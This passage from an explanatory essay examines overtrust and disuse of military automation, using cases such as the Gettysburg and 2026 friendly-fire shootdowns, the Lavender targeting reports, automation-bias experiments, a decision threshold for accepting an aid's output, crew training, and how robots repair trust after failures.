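Eyer's account, which relies on unnamed sources, suggests that several people had evidence the jet was friendly. One operator on the cruiser had received a valid IFF reply from the jet before the helicopter landing interrupted radar coverage. When the radar picked the jet up again, the ship misidentified it as a missile. Another operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the message got stuck in the computer. Somebody on the carrier said over the air defence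 radio circuit that the jet was friendly, but did not persist.

If these details are right, a correct identification did not reach the captain because of the computer, and people who knew better failed to make themselves heard. Neither problem came from trusting the machine's assessment. The operator who pressed the button did trust the machine to deliver the message. This is a different form of overtrust, and a spoken report would have made it harmless.

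The finding that people had enough time applies to the whole strike group, so it does not establish how long the Gettysburg's captain had between seeing a threatening track and deciding to fire. Investigators concluded that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that the team in the combat information centre could not help restore it. They still called the decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent" and placed most of the blame on the captain.

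The evidence is clearer for the minutes after the first shot. At 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who was monitoring the fight for the strike group's admiral, did not order anyone to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The second missile left the ship within about a minute of the first, and investigators found that the admiral should have stopped it. By then people could hear that something was wrong, so a faulty IFF cannot fully explain the delay.

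### Why the crew expected missiles

The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. A shortage of supply ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. A strike group official told investigators that they had worked through a list of tasks with no chance to find out what did not work and try something else.

The cruiser took no part in planning that night's air strikes, and its watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return. Because of the Houthi response, commanders then reassigned some strike aircraft to defend the ships. The captain, who had called superiors to raise concerns about the change, told investigators it came as a surprise.

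Observers on the Gettysburg came to believe that every friendly aircraft had already landed. This belief is a serious alternative explanation to overtrust. Anyone who believes this will treat a contact approaching the carrier as hostile whatever the IFF shows, and may take the lack of a reply merely as confirmation.

The answer to the fifth question therefore depends on what one imagines changing. If the IFF had worked, the jets would probably have appeared as friendly, and according to Eyer the ship could not have fired at them. If the IFF had been broken but everyone had known it, the team would have had a strong reason to ask the carrier by voice whether any jets were still in the air, though it might not have asked if it was sure they had landed. Trust in faulty equipment helped cause the shootdown, and the crew's ignorance of the flight plan may have mattered just as much.

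Other possible causes are harder to weigh. Business Insider reports that investigators thought fatigue may have played a part. Fatigue could have made every other problem worse.

Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted some responsibility. He wrote that an accurate assessment of the strike group's equipment and proficiency would have inspired "a questioning attitude" and more effective backup. Crews are more likely to question their equipment if senior officers have told them it is failing.

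### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

The five questions also help show when there is too little evidence to blame automation. On the night of March 1, 2026, US time, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait during the war with Iran. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reported that Kuwaiti air defences shot them down during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely.

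The "air defences" may have been a single fighter rather than the missile battery, such as Patriot, that many readers would assume. Air Data News, summarising reports in *The Wall Street Journal* and *Air & Space Forces Magazine*, says a Kuwaiti F/A-18 may have fired three missiles and brought down all three jets. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* adds that the fighter may have been responding to Iranian drones, and that US Central Command had not publicly confirmed the details.

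In June, three men who said they were Iranian pilots gave a different reason for the confusion. They claimed on Iranian state television that they had flown two F-5 fighters into Kuwait to attack an American base, and that their intrusion led to the mistake (Binnie, 2026, *Iran conflict 2026*). They had an obvious interest in taking credit, but the claim is not implausible, because Central Command had mentioned Iranian aircraft in its first statement.

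No official account of the cause seems to have appeared by early December 2026. If a fighter pilot fired the missiles, an investigator would want to know what the radar and IFF displays showed, whether a ground controller had declared the jets hostile, and whether the pilot could see them. A display might have mislabelled the F-15Es, or the pilot might have misidentified them by eye alone. One wrong belief about the formation could have led to all three shots, so the loss of three aircraft is not evidence of three separate errors.

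### The F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz

On December 4, 2026, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the coast of Oman. Early reports disagreed about why. *US F-16 That Crashed Near Iran Likely Taken Down by Friendly Fire* (DeCamp, 2026) relayed a *New York Times* report that investigators' leading theory was that a second F-16 had shot the jet down, and that the other possibility was an Iranian missile.

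In a preliminary assessment on December 6, Central Command blamed "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" after Iranian drone and missile attacks in the area, but did not identify the type of aircraft. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reports that an unnamed official confirmed American forces had fired on the F-16, but quotes no cause for the error. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, says it was unclear whether anything had hit the jet before it went down.

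The Pentagon announced the same day that it would use "incorrect targeting" instead of "friendly fire". The new term covers any attack on American or allied forces by their own side, though it may sound like a fault in a targeting system. The pilot of the other aircraft might have followed a wrong label, misheard a controller or locked on to the wrong contact. Until the findings of the full investigation come out, there is no more reason to blame automation than any of these.

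### Nine thousand people and an AI adviser

Investigations can show that a crew acted on bad information, but they rarely show how readily people follow a machine in general. Experiments can measure that tendency, and *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) did so with 9,000 adults from nine countries whose AI industries varied in size. Participants took the same aircraft identification test that the West Point cadets later took.

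Horowitz and Kahn also measured each person's background in AI, including their knowledge and use of it. People with the least background were slightly averse to the AI's advice. Those with a little more were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and the description of the adviser's competence also affected participants' decisions.

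Horowitz and Kahn did not assign people to learn about AI, so their experiment does not establish that a short course on AI would be worse for a crew than none. Those who already knew a little may have differed from the others in confidence or curiosity. General knowledge of AI is also different from knowing how a particular classifier fails, which is what a crew needs to learn.

A large public sample can reveal patterns like this one, which a few dozen pilots could not, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often trained crews make mistakes. Members of the public have no practice at identifying aircraft, no rules of engagement and nobody to answer to, and they face no danger if they hesitate. The cadets resisted wrong advice better, which suggests that these differences matter.

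Kahn and colleagues describe the cadet study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. But cadets are not experienced operators, and they worked alone. Kahn and colleagues accept that military AI carries other risks, including those that come from senior officers' decisions about the organisation, and suggest studying these with teams in a laboratory. The Gettysburg case would be a good model for such an experiment. Researchers could give one team member a correct identification, give the commander a faulty display, and record whether the correct answer reached the commander in time.

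### Twenty seconds for each target in Gaza

People may also accept a machine's output because their organisation has left them little room to do otherwise. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *'Lavender'*, published by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, that Israel's military had used an AI system of that name to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. His main sources, six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, said that Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 people.

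According to Abraham, officers had checked a sample of the system's output and found it about 90% accurate before the military approved its wide use. Some officers then spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. If the 10% error rate had held for the whole list, it would have included about 3,700 people by mistake. Checking a target's sex would catch only the mistakes that involved women.

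At 20 seconds per name, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Twenty seconds is long enough to notice an obvious mismatch but hardly long enough to examine why the system flagged someone. An officer working at that pace would not have seen any contrary evidence in the intelligence files.

The Israeli military disputed this account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether a person was a militant, and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it was lawful.

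The two accounts conflict over what the software did, but both could be partly right about the reviews, since officers under pressure may skip an independent examination that the rules require. Even if Abraham's sources are right, "automation bias" does not fully describe what happened. The military knew the estimated error rate and went ahead, so it may have judged the machine's accuracy correctly and accepted the mistakes. An individual officer might have doubted a name but had neither the time nor the instructions to investigate. Records of how long each review took, what the officer opened and how many names officers rejected would help distinguish misplaced trust from a policy of approving targets quickly.

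## Recognising disuse and deciding when refusal is right

A crew can also trust a machine too little. They may switch it off, ignore its alerts, redo its work by hand or leave it behind. Software can log when a system is off and how quickly a crew responds to each alert. If responses get slower from week to week, the crew may have stopped believing the alerts. Supply records show which robots crews take on missions. Work redone by hand is harder to spot, because the crew's final answer often matches the machine's, which makes it look as if they accepted the machine's answer. To detect it, testers have to time the job with and without the machine, or track where people look.

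None of this behaviour proves disuse, because the machine might not have helped. F-16 pilots would have had a reason to switch off Auto-GCAS if it had kept pulling up needlessly. To distinguish disuse from sensible refusal, an investigator must know how often the machine is right and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### When to accept an output

Suppose a machine's output has a probability *p* of being right. Accepting a wrong output costs *A*, and rejecting a right one costs *R*. A crew that accepts will pay (1 − *p*) × *A* on average, and a crew that rejects will pay *p* × *R*. Accepting is better when:

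(1 − *p*) × *A* < *p* × *R*

*A* < *p* × (*A* + *R*)

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*)

If the two mistakes do equal harm, the crew should accept any output that is more likely right than wrong. If the harm of accepting a wrong output (*A*) is nine times the harm of rejecting a right one (*R*), the threshold is 90%, and the crew should refuse an aid that is right 80% of the time. Over 100 outputs from that aid, accepting everything would mean 20 mistakes at nine units of harm each, or 180 units. Rejecting everything would mean 80 mistakes, but at one unit each they would do only 80 units of harm.

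The crew should judge how likely the aid is to be right about the output in front of them. An aid that is right 80% of the time overall might be right 97% of the time on clear images and 50% on blurred ones. If the crew's threshold for accepting an answer is a 90% chance that it is right, they should accept the aid's answers on clear images and refuse them on blurred ones.

The crew can often also check the output before deciding. In the 80% example, rejecting loses 0.8 units on average, so a check that always shows whether the output is right is worth making if the harm from the added time and danger is less than that. Checking is most valuable when the probability is close to the threshold, and least valuable when the output is almost certainly right or almost certainly wrong.

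People may also disagree about how serious each kind of error is. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results were the same. An operator who expects less blame for ignoring a correct warning than for acting on a false one may demand more certainty than the mission requires.

### When most alarms are false

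As the earlier example of rare hostile radar contacts showed, an accurate alarm can still be wrong most of the times it sounds. To work out when a crew should respond to one, suppose it catches 95% of threats and also sounds for 5% of harmless contacts, and that one contact in 100 is a threat. Among 10,000 contacts, the results would be:

| | Alarm sounds | Alarm stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
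| Threats | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless contacts | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| **Total** | **590** | **9,410** | **10,000** |

The alarm classifies 95% of contacts correctly, but only 95 of its 590 alerts are real, or about 16%. Under the acceptance rule, the crew should respond if missing a threat does more than about five times as much harm as a needless response. The rule easily justifies turning a camera towards the contact, but may not justify firing a missile.

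If one contact in five were a threat, as might happen during a raid, the same alarm would be right about 83% of the time. A crew that ignores it on a quiet patrol and obeys it during a raid may therefore be judging it consistently.

A second alarm can help too. If another sensor with the same error rates also sounded, the chance of a real threat in the original example would rise from 16% to about 78%. This assumes that the sensors' errors are independent, which may not have been true of the two Patriot batteries that reported the same false missile.

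*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* explains that car designers face the same problem with collision warnings. Military designers often accept false alarms on purpose. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021), for example, describes mine-detection software that flags doubtful objects in sonar images to reduce the risk of missing a mine. That choice makes sense if someone will examine each flagged object, but it may lead operators to trust and use the software less.

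### How reliable an aid has to be

In 2007 Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined the results of 16 studies and estimated that people do worse with an aid than without one if the aid is less than about 70% reliable. Participants in these studies could see the raw data and knew that the aid made mistakes.

The 70% figure is only a rough guide. In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) repeated the exercise more formally for the US Federal Aviation Administration, using 12 studies, and estimated the break-even point at 65%, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%. The 70% figure also doesn't account for how harmful each mistake is. An aid that is right 80% of the time exceeds 70% but fails the acceptance test if a wrong acceptance is nine times as harmful as a wrong rejection.

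An aid's measured reliability also depends on which cases are counted. Rein and colleagues studied whether Conflict Probe, which warns air traffic controllers up to 20 minutes before aircraft may come too close, was accurate enough to show on more screens. Controllers generally thought it gave too many false or needless alerts. Its reliability was above 72% when the researchers counted a large set of cases in which it had correctly stayed silent, but below 39% when they left those cases out. Similarly, the reliability of the alarm in the table falls from 95% to 16% if the 9,405 correct silences are excluded. Anyone who quotes a reliability figure for an aid should therefore explain which easy cases it includes.

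In the gauge-and-joystick experiment by Dixon and colleagues, described earlier, two of the groups had aids that were right in 60% of trials. Students whose aid gave false alarms did worse than students with no aid. They agreed with 93% of its true alarms but only 35% of its false ones, so they were using the gauge to tell many of them apart. Students whose aid missed failures agreed with all of its alarms, which were always true. When it missed a failure, they accepted its silence in only 5% of trials. Both groups were right to redo some of the machine's work, because their aids were so unreliable.

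People sometimes rely on bad aids and underuse good ones. *Transparent systems, opaque results* repeats Wickens and Dixon's comparison of a poor aid to a "concrete life preserver", which people cling to even when they would do better alone. They may have a good reason if the aid frees their attention for something more important. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, however, people made poor use of an aid that would be right about 93% of the time if it were equally prone to false alarms and misses. They gained less from it than pairs of people gained from working together, which the study attributes to "strong automation disuse".

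*Supporting detection of hostile intentions* reports that a person with an aid generally performs between the level of the person alone and that of the aid alone. When the aid is very good, the person's interventions therefore tend to make the result worse. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) set out to test one explanation, that people do a task by hand when their self-confidence exceeds their trust in the aid.

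### False alarms and misses in a drone task

*Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, February 2026) reports an experiment in which 68 people monitored simulated drones with the help of a collision-avoidance aid. To test whether false alarms do more damage than misses only because people notice them more, the researchers made both kinds of error equally noticeable. One version of the aid was always right, and the others were right 70% of the time (Yamani, 2025, *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*).

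False alarms and misses reduced trust by similar amounts, and trust grew during the experiment only when the aid was perfect. But the two kinds of error affected behaviour differently, which a trust questionnaire alone would not have revealed. People complied with alarms more often when the aid was prone to misses, and relied on its silence more often when it was prone to false alarms. Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance, described earlier, predicts this pattern.

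These results are compatible with Dixon's finding that false alarms reduce both compliance and reliance on silence. Jackson and colleagues found that misses reduced reliance on silence more than false alarms did, but false alarms may still have reduced it somewhat. Yamani also concedes that an error rate of about 30% was unrealistically high. People who encounter one error in 1,000 cases may respond differently.

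### Patriot loses its authority to fire

After Patriot shot down a second friendly aircraft in 2003, the US Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission from an Air Force controller. Hawley explains that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask for permission, and he thinks the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war.

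This order came from above, and the crews themselves had not refused to use the system. Whether the order was good depends on the target. Crews apparently engaged only one target as an anti-radiation missile, the Tornado, and that label was wrong, so there was a strong case for requiring permission before firing at targets labelled this way.

The case for refusing to fire is weaker with ballistic missiles. Nine of Patriot's 11 engagements in the war, or 82%, were against real missiles. If that rate had continued, refusing to fire would have been right only if shooting down a friendly aircraft was more than 4.5 times as bad as letting a missile through. A missile can kill far more people than a fighter carries if it lands among troops, but it may kill nobody if it lands in empty desert.

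However, the rate was unlikely to stay the same. If Iraq had few missiles left while thousands of friendly aircraft were still flying, most new missile labels would have been false. No more ballistic missiles came, which Hawley attributes to luck. Whether the order was rational or a gamble depends on whether commanders had good reason to expect so few missiles.

Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place. He also warned that operators can trust automation too little when many missiles arrive at once, because people who insist on controlling each engagement too closely may be overwhelmed. A restriction that was sensible at the end of one war could therefore become disuse in a later war if crews face such an attack.

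### Armed robots behind sandbags

In the summer of 2007, the US Army sent three SWORDS robots to Iraq. Each was a small tracked vehicle with a machine gun that a soldier aimed and fired by remote control. The following spring, Popular Mechanics reported that the Army had withdrawn them after a gun moved without a command. Danger Room's *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)* (2008) corrected the story. The robots were still in Iraq, but the Army was keeping them in fixed positions.

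Accounts differ about who made that decision and why. In *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*, an executive at the manufacturer, Foster-Miller, told Magnuson that senior Army leaders were uncomfortable sending the robots on combat missions. Kevin Fahey, the Army official in charge of ground combat systems, said a turret had moved by itself and "everybody lost confidence in it", although no gun had fired on its own. Years later, Magnuson wrote in *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots* that a robot's chassis had moved without a command during a demonstration for Army leaders shortly before deployment, and that the battlefield commander had ordered the robots to stay put.

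A Foster-Miller spokeswoman told Danger Room that the robot had made three uncommanded movements, all before it passed its safety certification in 2006. A loose wire caused one and a broken solder joint another, and the company had since doubled up the wiring and soldering. In the third, a motor overheated and shut down during a long test on a steep slope, and the robot slid downhill.

The soldiers themselves do not seem to have rejected the robots. StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2007) reports that the commander of the brigade that received them asked for 20 more. That request doesn't prove that the commander trusted the robots to move around, because they may have been useful as stationary sentries.

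The order to keep the robots still therefore came from above, and at first it was reasonable, because a machine gun that swings towards its own side could kill several soldiers. The Army could no longer send a robot around a corner ahead of its troops, but it could still use the guns to guard a position.

The decision is harder to defend if it is permanent. The Foster-Miller executive complained that the Army had not worked out tactics for armed robots, and could not without enough robots to train with. The Army had a requirement for 80 more but never fielded them. Three robots running for 10 hours a day on a closed range would log 3,000 hours in 100 days, enough to show whether the repairs had made uncommanded movements rare. Refusing a machine until it passes such a test is prudent, but without a test nobody can tell when to stop refusing it.

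### The helicopter crew that engaged autohover too late

In 2015 a US Army UH-60M helicopter crashed off the Gulf coast at night in fog, killing seven Marines and four Louisiana guardsmen. *How Automation Distrust Leads to Pilot Deaths*, by military researchers Brill, Rupert and Swanberg (2017), presents the crash as a case of deadly distrust of automation. The weather was worse than the crew's briefing had indicated, and the crew became disoriented shortly after take-off. They set up autohover, an automatic mode that holds the helicopter in place, but engaged it far too late.

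If autohover was working and could have steadied the helicopter, the delay was a mistake. A disoriented pilot in fog is a poor alternative to an automatic hover, so the crew should have been willing to use it even if they had some doubts.

But the delay is not enough evidence to call the crash disuse through distrust. Brill and colleagues ask why the crew were reluctant to use the automation, but give no evidence, such as cockpit conversation, that the crew doubted it. The pilots may not have realised they were disoriented, and so seen no reason to ask for help. They may have been too busy, or believed that autohover was already on. They had set it up, which suggests they meant to use it.

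The difference affects how to prevent another crash. A record of successful automatic hovers might persuade a pilot who distrusts the system to use it, but a pilot who doesn't notice the danger needs an earlier warning or automation that engages on its own.

### What senior officers say they trust

Senior officers decide whether crews may use a machine, as they did with Patriot and SWORDS. In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges. *Trust but Verify*, his Modern War Institute summary of what appears to be the same survey, reports a sample of nearly 100 officers and more than 800 responses. He calls this a convenience sample that does not represent the US military, or even the Army and Navy.

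In Lushenko's (2026) study, *AI, trust, and the war room*, each officer read nine scenarios about a large war in which the Army used a new AI technology. The scenarios randomly varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, precision, autonomy and regulator, and the civilian casualties. Officers rated their trust from 1 to 5, and Lushenko rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1.

Civilian casualties affected officers' trust in AI the most, and trust fell to 0.47 when casualties were highest. Trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least precise. It averaged 0.68 when people and the machine shared control, and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Officers also trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for strikes, and more under US or international regulation than under none. Trust did not clearly differ by whether the AI operated on the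 ground, in the air or in space, or by whether China or Russia had adopted it.

Lushenko concludes that officers remain sceptical of AI, although their average trust was slightly above 0.5, the midpoint of the scale, even for full autonomy. Of the averages he reports, only the one for the highest casualties fell below the midpoint. He also counts results as statistically significant if they would occur by chance up to 10% of the time, so some of the weaker results may be due to chance, such as the finding that officers who favoured congressional approval of military AI trusted it more.

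The survey is a poor guide to whether officers would refuse a machine. Its scenarios included how many people died and how much the technology helped the mission, which nobody knows when deciding whether to use it. The officers were also rating an Army technology used in a war, not advice on whether to start or end one, though Lushenko presents the findings as evidence about strategic decisions. He argues that the officers' attitudes carry over between levels of command, and suggests that researchers who disagree rewrite the scenarios to test this.

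In the officers' comments, one wanted strike systems to be more than 95% accurate if there was no human to hold accountable. Under the acceptance rule, 95% is the right threshold for someone who considers a wrong strike 19 times as bad as failing to make a right one. Another officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is". Acting on that view regardless of test results would lead to disuse, but the officer also accepted that AI would be a big part of the future.

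Officers can also approve a technology without trusting it, as Lushenko (2023) warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*. Counting the systems a force has approved or bought will therefore not reveal disuse. The Army, for example, shipped SWORDS robots to Iraq but kept them behind sandbags.

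## Training crews and repairing trust after a failure

Crews that overtrust a machine and crews that refuse to use it may both lack experience of when it works and when it fails. Training can provide some of that experience before a mission. After a failure in service, commanders have to decide how far the crew should still trust the machine and what would justify trusting it more.

### Five steps of training

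A crew preparing to fly with an uncrewed wingman could train in five steps: learn how it works, learn where it fails, practise with unannounced failures, practise taking over, and take a refresher after each software update.

The first step in training is to give the crew a rough picture of how the machine reaches its answers. In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) argue that people without such a picture can cope while things go well but often don't know what to do when something unexpected happens. If instructors don't supply one, trainees invent their own, which may be wrong. A briefing can also change trust without making anyone a better judge of the machine. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* cites a 2023 experiment in which telling people about a chatbot in advance changed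 how trustworthy and capable they thought it was.

For the second step, Hawley and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Wickens, Dixon and Ambinder, which suggests that people can manage imperfect automation if someone warns them what kind of mistakes it makes and why. A warning that the system confuses airliners with bombers when it detects them from behind is more useful than a warning that it is sometimes wrong. But Hawley's team doubted that even well-prepared operators could always recognise when to distrust the machine.

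The third step follows the Defense Science Board's advice to train Patriot crews on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) provides some experimental support for this. In the study, 24 people ran a simulated process plant with software that diagnosed faults. Experiencing rare software failures during training made people check the software's advice more thoroughly, but some complacency remained.

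Hawley's team estimated that after about three uses of a scenario, trainees recognise it and start to game it. A fault copied from an old accident can also become a routine drill, so instructors need varied failures. They also need sessions in which nothing fails, or crews may learn only to expect failures during training.

The fourth step is needed because automation deprives operators of practice. On a manual system, they work up from easy tasks to hard ones, but an automated system may leave them with nothing to do until it fails. Hawley and colleagues ask whether operators should therefore learn on a less automated system first, but leave the question to future research. A fighter pilot cannot manually fly an uncrewed wingman, so taking over would mean sending it home, giving its task to another aircraft, or identifying a contact with the fighter's own sensors. Crews should practise taking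 over with the units they will fight alongside, which the Gettysburg's crew had little chance to do.

The case for the fifth step, refreshers, rests mostly on analogy. An American air traffic controller who moves to a new centre has to repeat on-the-job training, though experienced controllers may finish it faster. A crew's qualification could similarly apply to only one version of the software. Crews need a refresher even when an update improves the machine, because a crew that has learned to reject a certain kind of label may keep rejecting it after the fault is fixed.

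### What Hawley wanted the Army to change

Hawley's team wrote its recommendations after studying the 2003 Patriot shootdowns. The Army's board of inquiry had called Patriot "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard".

The team wanted the Army to accept that the system's recommendations would be right most of the time but not always. The team pointed to nuclear submarines, aircraft carrier decks and air traffic control, where people treat a near miss as a sign that something is wrong with the whole system. One air traffic manager told them that 99.9% reliability would mean several dozen noticeable incidents every working day.

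Hawley's team wanted crews to build expertise on hard cases. Drills suit jobs with a fixed order of steps, such as setting up a launcher. In an air battle, an operator might perform every task correctly and still be "clueless" about the battle as a whole. The team recommended ambiguous scenarios in which trainees could make mistakes, with an expert coach to explain why each decision was good or bad. Much of the unit training it had watched was closer to free play, with little supervision or feedback.

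The Navy spent more than ten years on research after the Vincennes disaster and reached conclusions similar to those of Hawley's team about flexible decisions and team training. This agreement is encouraging, but Hawley's team did not compare Patriot crews trained in the old and new ways, so it could not say how many mistakes its programme would prevent.

### The price of experienced crews

Hawley's third recommendation was to give people longer to learn the job and keep them in it. His team compared how long several kinds of operator took to qualify:

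| Operator | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Army Patriot officer | About 8 months |
| US Army Patriot enlisted operator | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot officer | At least 31 months |
| US en route air traffic controller | 28–40 months |

The gap in actual practice is harder to judge because the Israeli figure includes general officer training and time spent working in a unit, while more than half of the American enlisted course covered maintenance. The team did not claim that the Israeli or air traffic controller training was the right length, and these figures do not show whether longer training reduces wrongful shootdowns.

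The team also cited an estimate that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert. Reaching 5,000 hours in two years would take about 48 hours of practice a week, with no weeks off.

Longer training costs much more if people soon move to another job. If operators stay for three years, one who qualifies in nine months gives the unit 27 months of qualified work, while one who takes 31 months gives it five. To keep the same number of seats filled, the army would need more than five times as many people with the longer training. If operators stayed for six years, it would need about 50% more. Instructors are expensive too, and the American air traffic academy uses roughly two for each student during simulator training.

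Armies have practical reasons to resist longer apprenticeships. Courses have fixed lengths, personnel offices reassign people, and longer training reduces the number of qualified crews a unit can report. There may be too few experts to coach everyone. Hawley's team also blames habit, summing up the attitude behind crew drills as "This is the way we do it, and any other way is wrong."

Some of this resistance is reasonable, since an army short of operators may prefer many adequate crews to a few excellent ones. But the US Army already lets its warrant officer pilots spend their whole careers flying while other officers move into command and staff jobs, and Hawley's team suggested treating Patriot operators similarly.

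### What the American services plan for wingmen and AI agents

Most American statements from 2026 about building trust in uncrewed wingmen, which the Air Force calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs), describe plans. In *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*, Stassis (2026) reports that Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary who no longer speaks for the service, said in July that trust would have to build up through simulations and exercises.

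The Air Force also wants to teach all its personnel the basics of AI. Aviation A2Z's *US Air Force Launches AI Training Program for All Airmen* (2026) reported in May that the service was still finishing the course material and had not announced a start date. The Air Force should test the course before relying on it, since Horowitz and Kahn found the most automation bias among people who knew a little about AI.

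AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, raise similar problems. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, writes that making leaders and operators comfortable with them will require new doctrine, training and permissions. But comfort is a risky goal, because a crew can be comfortable with an agent it trusts too much. The volume of output is also a problem. ExecutiveGov describes an experiment in which two AI systems produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 military problems within an hour. A person checking them at that pace would have about 0.6 seconds for each one.

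*F-15EX Eagle II and MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fly Together During Valiant Shield* (D'Urso, 2026) describes a crewed fighter flying with Boeing's Ghost Bat drone during a Pacific exercise. In October, as described earlier, an F-22 pilot directed a drone wingman in flight. *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* (Trevithick, 2026) adds that F-22s will be the Air Force's first fighters to command these drones. In November, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported that drone wingmen had flown in formation and carried out tactics for fighting aircraft beyond visual range.

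The next step is a larger exercise called Emerald Flag. Trevithick and Altman (2026) report in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* that the Air Force's drone wingmen left for it in early December. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, whose unit is preparing the drones for service, said in September that small steps would build "intangibles like trust". He expected lessons about such intangibles to be as valuable as learning whether the radio works.

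| Activity | Status in early December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Basic AI course for all Air Force personnel | Planned | None yet |
| Doctrine and permissions for AI agents | Still needed | None yet |
| F-22 pilot directs a wingman | Done | The pilot could direct it in flight |
| Wingmen fly in formation and use combat tactics | Done | The drones could carry out both |
| Emerald Flag | Drones have left for the exercise | None yet |

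The completed flights tested the drones and their controls. They provide little evidence about whether pilots would overrule a wingman at the right moments.

The services also have to decide how much training should use live flights. In 2025 the Navy instructor Mark Jbeily said in TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen* that pilots would need both simulation and live flights. A wingman may be hundreds of miles away, so a simulator can reproduce much of what the pilot would experience. But Jbeily thought pilots also had to fly with real drones, much as they fire real missiles in training, and to discuss afterwards why a drone had acted as it did. Simulators can cheaply show a pilot hundreds of mistaken identifications, but only the kinds their designers thought to include, so live flights are better for revealing other kinds.

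### Explanations, apologies and promises

After a mistake, a machine can explain what happened, apologise, promise to do better or perform well next time. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) compares several verbal responses from delivery robots. In the short explanation, the robot says that it mixed up the room numbers. In the long one, it says that a smudge on its cameras caused the mistake and that a staff member has cleaned the lens. A third response combines an apology with a promise, and the last is a denial. Someone could check the lens, but the promise gives no evidence that the next delivery will go better.

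In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), participants' trust in a robot averaged 65.3 at first, rose to 76.5 after a successful delivery and fell to 57.0 after a scripted failure. An apology made participants feel better about the interaction but only partly restored their belief in the robot's reliability. After one failure, 90% were willing to try again, but only 63% after two. Participants aged 18 to 24 reacted most strongly to success and failure, and soon lost the trust that the apology had restored.

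Verbal repairs such as apologies, explanations and promises all become less effective as failures accumulate, according to a research summary in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026). The summary adds that a robot loses more trust by breaking a promise than by failing again after a simpler repair. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites an experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which no repair fully restored trust, but the robot kept making mistakes, so trust may not have had time to recover.

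How a robot accounts for a failure can affect how much trust it regains. *WSM-Aware HRI* reports that apologies in which a robot accepts responsibility can restore trust better than denials, which are sometimes worse than no response. In a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen, described in *When Robots Say No*, the explanations that restored trust best blamed outside causes. These findings are compatible, because the first compares apologies with denials and the second compares explanations with each other. A crew needs to know the true cause, even if blaming something else would restore more trust. If an autonomous wingman's software is at fault, for example, blaming the weather would leave the pilot trusting the aircraft too much in clear skies.

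The best time to try to repair trust is also uncertain. *Active Trust Management* cites a review that found apologies more effective soon after a failure. But in a simulated emergency studied by Robinette and colleagues, fewer people followed a robot out of a building if it had tried to repair trust right after its mistake than if it waited until the emergency.

A successful apology is dangerous because it can raise trust without making the machine more reliable. If a reliable machine made a rare mistake, restoring the crew's trust is helpful. If the mistake revealed a serious fault, trust should stay low until someone repairs the fault, but the machine could make the same apology in both cases. The people who felt better about the delivery robot but still doubted its reliability were fairly sensible, because good performance is better evidence of reliability than an apology.

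### Keeping trust just high enough

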